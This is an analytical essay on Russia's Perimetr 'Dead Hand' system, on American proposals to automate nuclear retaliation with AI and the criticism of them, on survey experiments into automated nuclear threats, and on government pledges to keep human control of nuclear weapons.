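The table uses the version with duty officers, which most accounts support.

| Step | Stage | Position of people |
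|---|---|---|
| A senior official switches the system on | Decision | In the loop |
| Sensors register a nuclear explosion | Threat detection | Out of the loop |
| Equipment checks the link to the General Staff | Decision | On the loop while the link works, out of it afterwards |
| Duty officers receive authority and act on it | Decision | In the loop |
| Command rockets broadcast the order | Command receipt | Out of the loop |
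| Missiles fire | Launch | Out of the loop |

The link check belongs to the decision stage because it determines who has the authority to decide. Planners choose the targets beforehand, as they do for any prepared strike. No published account mentions engagement assessment.

People act twice before Perimetr launches anything, so a Russian official could truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop. But both actions depend on threat detection, which may involve no people. The official who switches the system on may not know whether an attack is real, and the duty officers learn of the attack mainly from sensors that nobody has checked.

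The sensors also perform only part of threat detection, because they can detect an explosion but not identify who was responsible. An American, Chinese, British or French warhead would set them off, and so would a Soviet warhead that exploded by accident.

### How automatic it was

Nobody seriously disputes that the command rockets existed. The argument is about whether a person had to act before they took off.

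General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine in the 1980s, said the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development". According to Burr and Savranskaya, several other officials told the same interviewers that the Soviet Union had deployed an automatic trigger for use only in crises. One of them, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, described a system that would launch every missile after detecting a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure, even if all the command centres were destroyed.

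Viktor Surikov, who had helped to run a missile research institute, gave a third version. He said designers had completed an automatic system, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, later chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Yet Korobushin is a leading witness that the automatic trigger existed. One of the two men may have misremembered, or they may have been talking about different designs. The interviews took place years after the events, and a senior officer might know only part of a secret programme.

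Some of the disagreement comes from the word "automatic". Vitaly Katayev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the system was operational by the early 1980s, earlier than the date usually given for its entry into service. He also said it was not completely automatic, because people had to activate it in a crisis. His statement describes the beginning of the sequence, but not whether anybody had to act at the end.

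Blair's 1993 account is similarly ambiguous. He called the system a "doomsday machine" and wrote that it was totally automated apart from a small team needed for "certain mechanical procedures". If those procedures were necessary, the team could have stopped a launch by refusing to carry them out. But the word "mechanical" suggests nobody expected the team to exercise judgement. Blair later called the system semi-automatic.

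The version with duty officers has the best support. Yarynich worked directly on the system and wrote a newspaper article about it titled "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". The journalist David Hoffman describes three officers in a globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. He says Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system and thought it was crazy. Podvig also holds that Perimetr needs a final human action.

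These accounts are not completely independent of one another, and Yarynich had some reason to present his work as safe. Soviet designers had also removed people from a critical system before. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that Oko, the satellite system behind the 1983 false alarm, was originally meant to include a visual channel for operators to evaluate warnings. The designers dropped it, arguing that experts had written the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be influenced by emotion. The same argument would have favoured an automatic trigger for Perimetr.

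A fully automatic mode is possible but unproven. The witnesses who describe one contradict each other, and no public test record shows sensors launching a command rocket without human action.

### What is known of the present system

Perimetr is a backup to Kazbek, the command network Russia normally relies on. Kazbek's portable terminals are the country's "nuclear briefcases". According to Ryabikhin, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one, and the rocket forces need a code from at least two of the three before they may use nuclear weapons. Perimetr is meant to take over if Kazbek and the separate command systems of the rocket forces, navy and air force have all been destroyed.

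In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the rocket forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimetr existed and was on combat duty. In November 2018 a Russian news agency reported that Russia had modernised the system, according to a translation in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. The official statements don't specify what changed, whether duty officers still have to act, or how often anyone has switched the system on.

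Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed information that Perimetr's central component runs on artificial intelligence software. He gives no evidence and describes the system's capabilities as unknown. Perimetr wouldn't need machine learning to follow the rules that Yarynich described, so a claim that it contains "AI" might refer only to those rules.

Russia may also be making it more common to bypass crews. Ryabikhin writes that the next version of the ordinary command network, due to start arriving after 2016, would send combat orders directly to missile launchers. If it works as he describes, a missile could receive its order without a crew's help even when the president is alive and gives the order normally.

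In 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev publicly referred to Dead Hand during an exchange with Donald Trump, who then said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. The episode showed that Russian politicians can use the system's reputation as a threat, but revealed nothing about how the system works.

### The argument that it gave leaders time

Yarynich believed that Perimetr made a mistaken launch less likely because a leader who received a warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the crisis would pass. If it was real, retaliation would follow even if the leader died. Without Perimetr, the same leader might fire on an uncertain warning for fear of never getting another chance.

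Perimetr was meant to let Soviet leaders put off the decision to launch, which had an obvious appeal because they were not always calm or healthy. Burr and Savranskaya report that during a command exercise in 1972, a general saw Leonid Brezhnev tremble when asked to press a button, and Brezhnev asked Grechko whether it was definitely an exercise. Brezhnev had a massive stroke in 1976 but remained in office.

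A simple model shows when the argument works. Suppose a leader thinks that a warning has probability p of being real. Firing immediately has a cost C if the warning is false. If the warning is real, waiting costs L × D, where D is the value the leader places on retaliating with full force and L is the share of that retaliation that waiting would lose. Firing then looks better than waiting only if

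p > C / (C + L × D)

For simplicity, this example assumes that C and D are equal, although most people would consider starting a nuclear war by mistake much worse than failing to retaliate fully. It also assumes that, after an attack, a launch order has a 20 percent chance of getting through without Perimetr and 80 percent with it. The table shows how confident the leader would have to be in the warning before firing.

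| Missiles that survive the attack | Confidence needed without Perimetr | Confidence needed with Perimetr |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 83% |
| Half | 53% | 63% |

If all the missiles survive, Perimetr lowers L from 0.8 to 0.2 and makes the leader much more willing to wait. If half are lost, it lowers L only from 0.9 to 0.6, and the leader still has a strong reason to fire early. Perimetr can protect the launch order but not the missiles that receive it, so its benefit was limited for the Soviet Union, which kept most of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, many of them in fixed silos. It would have helped more as the country added mobile launchers.

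No public evidence shows that a Soviet leader ever relied on Perimetr in this way, either. Petrov's false alarm came more than a year before the system entered service, so it can't serve as a test. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet defence leaders came to put more emphasis on launch on warning, which may mean they didn't completely trust other methods of retaliation.

The benefit also depends on Perimetr surviving. In a 2018 interview that Russian Defense Policy translated, General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, suggested that the system might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty banning ground-based intermediate-range missiles. He said that if the United States deployed such missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to give up retaliation in favour of striking first. This is the reverse of Yarynich's argument, because leaders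 who wait because they trust Perimetr may no longer do so if they lose that trust.

Still, the basic argument is sound for a state that would otherwise fire on warning and whose missiles are likely to survive. But it supports any reliable way of retaliating after the leaders are dead, not just one that uses sensors and an automatic transfer of authority.

### Secrecy and false triggers

The Soviet government kept Perimetr secret, so for years the system could not have deterred an American decapitation strike. American intelligence watched the 1984 test without understanding it, and Blair published his account only in 1993. If an American president had ordered a limited strike on Moscow's command posts in the belief that it would paralyse the Soviet arsenal, the strike could instead have caused a massive launch.

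The secrecy fits Yarynich's account of the system's purpose. If it existed to reassure Soviet leaders, only they had to know about it. But a system known only to them is harder to defend as a deterrent, and an enemy's ignorance of it is still dangerous.

Requiring both an explosion and a dead link seems to protect strongly against error. Suppose, using invented figures, that when the system is switched on during a crisis, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly indicate a nuclear attack and a 1 in 100 chance that the link fails. If the two are independent, they occur together once in 100,000 such crises.

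Misleading sensor readings and loss of the link may not be independent, because one event can cause both. A large conventional explosion near the bunker might shake the seismic sensors, create a pressure wave and cut a cable. An accidental nuclear explosion would correctly set off every sensor and could also destroy the link. If half of the misleading sensor readings came from events that also cut the link, a false trigger would occur about once in 2,000 such crises, 50 times as often as if the two were independent. Adding other kinds of sensor would help if one instrument were faulty, but an accidental nuclear explosion would set them all off.

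A fully automatic system would launch at that point. With duty officers, the outcome depends on whether they can tell a real attack from a false trigger, which would be unusually hard because their instruments would show much the same thing in either case. Petrov could reason about the number of missiles and telephone his superiors, but the bunker officers would have authority only because they could not reach theirs.

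Suppose the officers would launch in 80 percent of real attacks. If a false alarm looks identical to them, they would also launch in about 80 percent of false alarms. Their presence would then prevent a fifth of both mistaken and intended launches, without making any particular launch more likely to be correct. People can improve the system's accuracy only if they have evidence that the sensors don't provide, such as reports over a radio link to another region.

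The officers could also wait. Unlike a president launching under attack, they would know that the first strike had already landed, and some missiles would have survived it. If they listened for radio stations or military traffic for an hour, they might learn that most of the country was untouched. But the command rockets and the bunker could come under attack during that hour, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the officers' instructions allowed them to wait.

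Dividing the decision in two also creates a moral hazard, because each side has a reason to treat the other as responsible for the launch. The official who switches on Perimetr can think of it as a precaution, since three people in a bunker will decide later whether to launch. Those three can think the leadership already decided when it switched the system on.

### The American answers

The United States faced the same problem and relied more on people. Harvey lists "enduring control of surviving forces" among the basic functions of American nuclear command. Control includes holding weapons back and stopping a war, neither of which Perimetr can do, according to published accounts.

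*Airborne command posts* are aircraft from which officers can take over if command centres on the ground are destroyed. From 1961 to 1990, the US Air Force always kept one in the air, code-named Looking Glass, with a general on board. An enemy could not easily target a plane whose position it didn't know. The general could talk to other commanders, compare reports and send different orders to different forces. The E-6B aircraft that can fire Minuteman missiles by radio continue part of this work. But an aircraft needs fuel and somewhere to land, so officers may be able to command from one for hours or days but not indefinitely.

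The United States also had command rockets until 1991, in the Emergency Rocket Communications System. Like the Soviet rockets, they carried a recorded launch order and could replace a damaged radio network. But they sent the order to crews who still had to authenticate it and turn their keys, whereas the Soviet rockets replaced the launch crews.

The closest American counterpart to Perimetr's transfer of authority is *delegation in advance*, which Clinton ended in about 1993. Blair noticed that both depended on much the same conditions, a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with the leadership. Senior American commanders judged for themselves whether those conditions held, while Perimetr relied on equipment to determine this.

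People could judge the conditions more intelligently than Perimetr's equipment. A general who lost contact with Washington could ask whether there had been a storm, try another commander or notice that only one city had been hit. But a rebellious or panicked officer might have claimed that the conditions held when they didn't. Perimetr's duty officers had no authority to launch until somebody switched the system on and the sensors and link check had given their results, so the Soviet arrangement may have been safer against a rogue commander.

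Britain also relies on people, but leaves less to their judgement. Each prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if the government has been destroyed. The prime minister can consider this choice in peacetime, but a commander at sea must still work out alone whether a loss of contact with Britain means the country has been destroyed.

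The American arrangements show that a state can prepare for the death of its leaders without using sensors to determine who takes over. They require many trusted officers, aircraft that can survive an attack, and commanders the government doesn't fear. The Soviet leadership preferred to limit control to very few people, which helps explain why it turned to machines. Some American analysts have since called for the United States to build its own Dead Hand.

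## Proposals to automate retaliation and an experiment on such threats

The best-known American proposal came from Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, who had both helped design Air Force courses on nuclear command. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct their forces. Their most radical suggestion was to have the president choose responses in advance and leave artificial intelligence to carry them out.

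### Shrinking time and four ways to deal with it

Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin feared that the next generation of weapons would cut it again. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They also worried about stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low, take roundabout routes and can be fired from launchers disguised as shipping containers. An enemy could use a few of these to destroy command posts and communication links before the main attack, so that no order would get out.

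They considered three other responses before turning to automation. The first was to put US land-based missiles on roads and railways and plan to absorb a first strike. This would mean accepting many American deaths and possibly the loss of the leadership, and it would overturn a modernisation plan estimated to cost $494 billion over ten years. The second was to improve intelligence on enemy preparations and strike first, which they called "antithetical to American values", though perhaps better than the destruction of American society. The third was to place weapons close to adversaries, so that they would have as little time to respond as Americans did and would want to negotiate. They believed this approach had produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it would fail if one power, such as China, refused to take part.

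The fourth option was an AI-based command system. Lowther and McGiffin were more cautious about it than their title suggests. They wrote that AI was not a panacea, that a learning system would have no series of nuclear wars to learn from, and that AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They also said they mainly wanted the problem to be taken seriously, whichever option the country chose.

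Their proposal does not address the problem of undetected attacks. Automation speeds up the response to a detected attack, but the stealthy missiles in their argument are dangerous largely because they may go undetected. Software cannot respond to an undetected missile until it explodes.

Automation would also save less time than it seems if the system still had to wait for radar to confirm an attack. In Blair's timeline, radar picks up the attack between minutes 10 and 15, and the Pentagon starts to write the order at minute 18. A machine that acted as soon as radar confirmed the attack would therefore save about three to eight minutes. To save more, it would have to launch on satellite data alone.

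### What the machine would do

"Automated response" can describe several different systems. The two men described their design more fully about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into a system with a manual and an automatic mode.

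| Stage | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection | Algorithms assess the sensor data, and people step in if the algorithms disagree | The same |
| Decision | The system shows the president the closest choice made in advance, and the president decides | The system matches the attack to the closest choice made in advance |
| Command receipt | The system helps the president's order reach the forces | The system authorises the response itself |
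| Targeting | Prepared with each response | Prepared with each response |
| Launch | Not specified | Not specified |
| Engagement assessment | Not specified | Not specified |

The manual mode is decision support, and it is appealing. According to the proposal, presidents do not take part in the regular exercises for nuclear command, so a real attack would be "on-the-job training at its worst". A president who had already thought about possible attacks would probably decide better, even without new software.

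In automatic mode, the president chooses the responses months or years before an attack and has no role once it comes. Lowther and McGiffin argue that the AI would have no decision-making authority, because the president would have made every choice. But the software would still determine which scenario had occurred. If it misidentified a limited strike as the start of an all-out one, it would carry out the response the president had chosen for an all-out attack. In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin had stressed that their system, unlike Perimetr, would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

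The published design also leaves open whether launch crews could still question the order or whether it would go straight to the missiles.

It would also be hard to cover enough scenarios. If planners distinguished four possible attackers, four sizes of attack, four kinds of target and whether a conventional war had already begun, there would be 128 combinations. At 15 minutes each, the president would need 32 hours to go through them, and a real attack could still match none of them. The president's view of the right response might also change during a crisis, which would make the earlier choices out of date.

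The main safeguard is that several algorithms of different design must all agree before the system passes on an assessment. This should reduce false alarms if the algorithms make different mistakes, but it also makes the system more likely to stall during a real attack. If three algorithms each independently recognise 95 percent of real attacks, all three will recognise an attack only 86 percent of the time. In the other 14 percent, apart from the rare attacks that all three miss, a person would have to step in under the same time pressure the system was meant to remove.

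The authors point out that early B-52 bombers carried a similar device, informally called the dead man's switch, which would detonate the nuclear weapons if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. That device could work only once a crew was flying a mission, whereas the proposed system could start the nuclear response by itself.

### The replies

In *Strangelove redux*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) reported that the pair wanted to give AI control over the launch button. This was a fair reading, since their article proposed letting AI "detect", "decide" and "direct", but Field's summary left out the president's advance choices. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He said that AI had been one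 of four options and that he wanted to draw attention to a neglected command system. He also thought time pressure might force leaders to decide before anyone detected an attack.

Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom the later article quotes, thought that responding "that's crazy" was as unhelpful as a vague call for an automated response system. They wanted a debate about the technical merits of particular uses of AI. The two modes in the later article partly address their criticism.

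Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, wrote the most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?* (2019), in which he denied that the new Russian weapons had changed much. Avangard, the hypersonic glider, is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long route, so leaders would have more time before it landed. The Poseidon torpedo cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska and would probably not get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real danger, but have been for decades. In his view, Russia built these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

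O'Brien's argument is the more convincing one on long-range weapons, although ground radars pick up gliders late, so some of the extra flight time would pass before they could confirm the attack. His case is weaker on cruise missiles, because the vulnerability to them still exists even if it is old. But he offered cheaper remedies for it: more mobile command posts, backup communications, letters of last resort for submarine commanders, and mid-air refuelling to keep the president's aircraft up longer.

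O'Brien also objected that the system's data would be unreliable. A program that plays the board game Go always knows where every piece is, but in a nuclear crisis the enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and a conventional war might destroy the sensors and links that the system relied on. If the system treated lost data as a sign of attack, it could start a war by mistake, but if it ignored lost data, it might fail to respond to the attack it was built for. He admitted that people would struggle with this as well.

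He did want machines to help with intelligence. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and others of it unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the two sets until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Before then, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that it held nuclear warheads. Software that linked the photographs in time could have warned them, and a mistaken link would only have given an analyst something to check.

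O'Brien ended by arguing that nobody can hold a computer accountable for killing millions of people. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) also reserves launch decisions for human leaders. Lowther answered such objections by saying that critics expect AI to be perfect, while people make mistakes through stress, bias and groupthink. He credited layers of safeguards, which an AI system would also need, with preventing nuclear disaster. That is a good argument for AI as one layer among several, but in automatic mode the machine would replace the president's judgement of the actual attack, which is one of those layers.

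### Why giving up control can make a threat believable

Lowther and McGiffin mostly present automation as a way to retaliate in time. A separate argument for automation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied threats that would be irrational to carry out. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to.

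A nuclear threat between two countries that can destroy each other has the same problem. Carrying it out would bring retaliation, so the adversary may assume that a sane leader would not do it. A computer has no such concern unless somebody programs it in. Suppose the adversary would gain G by crossing a line if there were no response, and lose L if there were one. If q is the chance of a response, crossing the line is a bad bet when

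q > G / (G + L)

If an adversary would lose nine times as much from retaliation as it would gain from an unanswered attack, the probability of retaliation, q, has to be above 10 percent to deter it. A leader who would carry out the threat 5 percent of the time will not deter this adversary, but a machine that would respond 95 percent of the time will. With these invented figures, the adversary would be deterred even if it thought there was only about a 6 percent chance that the machine was in control.

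An automatic launch device can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Schelling imagined such a device as a "little black box". According to War on the Rocks, it deters because its owner makes clear to the other side what will trigger it, so there is no point in testing the owner's nerve. Perimetr could not deter in this way for years because the Soviets kept it secret.

The adversary may also know of the claim but not believe it. Leaders rarely like to give up control over their most important decisions, and they could leave themselves a hidden override. An override would make the system safer, but if the adversary suspected one, the threat would again depend on the leader's willingness to carry it out. A public test would show only that the system works, not that it is switched on and has no override.

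An automated threat can make the world more dangerous even if both sides believe it. Suppose adversaries cross the line in 10 percent of crises when a leader controls the response, and the leader carries out the threat 5 percent of the time. Nuclear war then follows in 0.5 percent of crises. If a machine halves the number of crossings but retaliates against 95 percent of them, nuclear war follows in almost 5 percent of crises. The machine would reduce the danger only if it cut crossings from 10 percent to below about half a percent, even without counting launches on false signals. The adversary would also be unable to avoid war by apologising or withdrawing after the trigger. If both sides bind themselves in this way, neither can back down to prevent a war.

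### The Estonia experiments

No country is known to have used an automated system to make a nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory with surveys in Britain. They recorded their predictions before collecting the data. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine had formally ended in 2025.

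In one version, Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In the automated version, he added that Russian AI systems would launch the weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order to the military and, in the automated version, that the AI launch system was on.

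The researchers then measured the threat's credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured its effectiveness by asking whether Britain should join NATO in using missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake when NATO had not crossed the line.

The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public and told them bluntly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, involved about 1,060 members of the public and left that sentence out because a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 members of parliament. Each member of the public saw only one of the two explicit threats, but the MPs saw both, in random order, because there were so few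 MPs.

| Effect of automation, compared with the same threat under Putin's control | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | Higher, not significant | 9 points higher |
| Expected chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

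In the first study, the effect on credibility had a p-value below 0.001, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if automation had no effect. Assuming a conventional two-sided test, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 20 points at the widest. In the same study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent under the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that many felt bound by NATO's promise to defend Estonia or thought Russia was bluffing.

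The evidence from MPs is weaker. They were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, with a p-value of about 0.02. If that comes from a two-sided test, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. In a group of 117, the difference amounts to a net change of ten or eleven people. On the full seven-point scale, it was only 0.18. Only one of the three main questions MPs answered showed a significant difference, and a strict correction for asking three questions would raise the p-value to about 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

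The results are also inconsistent. Automation made the public more likely to believe the threat, but in the second study it did not reliably make people back down. Automation made MPs more willing to back down, although they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' responses. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to give voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. The MPs may also have noticed the difference between the two versions and felt that it ought to matter, though the researchers cite evidence that this kind of design rarely distorts results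 much.

The public, unlike the MPs, expected more accidents from the automated system. The MPs may have assumed that a state would test such a system thoroughly before switching it on. That assumption would make politicians less reluctant to adopt one. Fear of accidents can also help the country making the threat, because an adversary may back down to avoid a malfunction as well as a deliberate strike.

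### The costs of making the threat explicit

The earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop*, also compares the explicit nuclear threats with a vaguer warning that all respondents read first. In that warning, Putin told NATO not to attack his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, 35 percent of the public in the first study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56 percent thought so, and support for attacking fell from 54 to 45 percent.

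Explicit threats also backfired by making the public see Russia as more dangerous, increasing support for a significant rise in military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament. These effects were not significantly larger when the threat was automated than when it was explicit but under Putin's control. Alarm was already high after any nuclear threat, so it may have had little room to rise. The researchers had no space to ask MPs these questions.

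For MPs, making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. Average opposition to crossing the line rose by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale when Putin named nuclear weapons, and by another 0.2 when he handed control to a computer. The vague warning always came first, so some of the 0.4-point rise might come from reading a second, more alarming version of the story. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two explicit threats.

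A leader who wanted to frighten NATO could therefore get much of the benefit by making an explicit threat and keeping control of the weapons. The harm from an armed and hostile neighbour would come later, however, and a leader in a crisis might give it little weight.

### From coercion to retaliation

In the scenario, Russia has invaded a country and threatens to use nuclear weapons first if conventional forces try to drive it out. Lowther and McGiffin propose a different kind of threat, to respond to a nuclear attack on the United States.

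The difference affects how much credibility automation can add. NATO has reason to doubt that Putin would risk nuclear war over Estonia, and a machine could remove that doubt. There is much less doubt that an American president would respond to a nuclear attack on American cities. If an adversary already puts that chance at 90 percent, even a machine certain to retaliate can add only 10 percentage points. It could add more if the adversary expected to kill the president first, but the experiments did not test that situation. The respondents were also British and were not asked whether to launch a nuclear attack, whereas an American system would have to deter leaders in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang from launching one.

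The MPs' caution is the finding most likely to generalize. The later article in War on the Rocks suggests that a president in a crisis could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary. Foreign leaders might hold back because they could not predict or bargain with a machine, even if they had never doubted that the president would retaliate. They might also fear an accident and raise the alert level of their own forces, a reaction the surveys did not measure.

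The results also give an aggressor a reason to call an automated system defensive. A country could build one to survive a decapitation strike and later connect it to a different trigger, such as aircraft approaching territory it had seized. Outsiders would struggle to detect the change.

### What Schwartz and Horowitz now think

In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz returned to the subject in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They describe the effects as "meaningful but modest" and say that automation is far from a sure way to coerce an opponent. They expect most leaders to avoid it, with possible exceptions in countries that fear decapitation, are losing a conventional war or do not trust their own military.

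If automated threats work, states also have a reason to bluff by claiming a system they don't have. Nobody could easily verify that the system existed, because a state would not show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. A leader caught lying would have more trouble making the next threat believable. But advances in AI have made it easier to believe that a state could build such a system.

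Schwartz and Horowitz say their results suggest that an adversary may not need to be certain the system is real, and that a reasonable chance could be enough. The theory supports this, as the 6 percent in the earlier example shows, but the surveys do not, because every respondent who read about an automated threat also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. The obvious next experiment would be to tell some respondents that the agencies were sure, others that they were divided, and others that they suspected a bluff.

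They advise NATO countries not to automate launch, and to threaten sanctions against states that do. They also recommend strengthening forces that can survive a first strike and using wargames to work out how to respond to an automated threat. Stronger forces would make a country less tempted to automate, but would do less about an aggressor who wants the system for blackmail. Wargames are probably more useful against such an aggressor, because a government that has already discussed how to judge a claim of automated launch is less likely to give in to a bluff or dismiss a real system.

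### Human error as a safeguard

Schwartz and Horowitz want people to keep control because machines can fail. In "Salvific User Error" (*Survival* 68.2, April–May 2026), Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues that human failings are useful. According to the Russian outlet RTVI, which quotes the article at length, he draws on Schelling and the strategist Bernard Brodie to argue that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reconsider. Doubt, fear and caution, which machines lack, make people slow to act and so give them a chance to notice a mistake. He accepts AI for analysing data and making systems more reliable, but not for launch decisions.

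Some of Orlando's evidence about AI is becoming dated, such as ChatGPT-4's failure to explain its reasoning. His broader argument depends more on history, and its weakest part is his use of Stanislav Petrov. Orlando says that Petrov's superiors would "almost certainly" have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack. Podvig's account of the command posts above Petrov, and of Soviet plans to wait for explosions, makes that very doubtful. Orlando's other main example, the moonrise alarm of 1960, shows officers checking a radar as their procedures required, which supports the value of human checks but not of human error.

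The remembered cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the false alarms that somebody caught. Fear and confusion can make a mistake worse as easily as they can prevent one, and the hesitation that helps during a false alarm does harm when the warning is real. Petrov had a reason to doubt the computer that did not come from his fallibility. The case for keeping people in the decision is stronger if it rests on their ability to use evidence that the machine lacks.

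Orlando doubts that any ban on automated launch could be guaranteed, and he concedes that an attacker who suspects an automatic, conscienceless response will be more reluctant to attack. He compares this to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains from seeming irrational. He can concede this without supporting the construction of such a system, because the suspicion deters attackers whether or not the system exists. But a rival with the same suspicion may actually automate its own forces.

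## Government pledges of human control, read stage by stage

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised or endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. The Arms Control Association lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. The statements sound similar, but some cover everything from the first warning to the launch, while others cover only the decision to use the weapons.

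### What the governments promised

Britain said in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The following month, Britain, France and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. They made this promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). France's report to the 2026 review conference refers to it.

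The Biden administration went slightly further in October 2022. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". General Cotton's promise to the Senate in 2025 used almost the same words.

The Trump administration repeated the pledge in its own NPT report in May 2026, but dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". It now promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. The change could make the pledge stronger, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it not critical, or weaker, because a single person somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy it.

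Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on much less in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". India's foreign secretary said similarly in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". A Chinese white paper of November 2025 is broader but less precise, calling for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. Pakistan supports the principle of human control and, like Britain, France and the United States, endorsed a 2024 summit document that repeats the wording about informing and executing.

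In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act, Congress made it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section mentions the functioning of weapons systems, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It sets no penalty and requires no report. It also supports the use of AI in early warning networks. Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI there while people keep the final authorisation.

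Russia took the longest to say anything specific. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control over weapons with AI was an important constraint, but it opposed including phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. Its report to the 2026 NPT conference says that the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, calls this encouraging and reports no known earlier Russian statement like it.

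The Russian wording fits Perimetr awkwardly, because the system is meant for use when the president is probably dead. Officials could still point to the two human actions that most accounts of the system describe.

### The UN resolution and its opponents

The most detailed text comes mainly from states without nuclear weapons. Mexico sponsored UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other governments how they carry out those policies.

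The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee that handles disarmament had approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it in December. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

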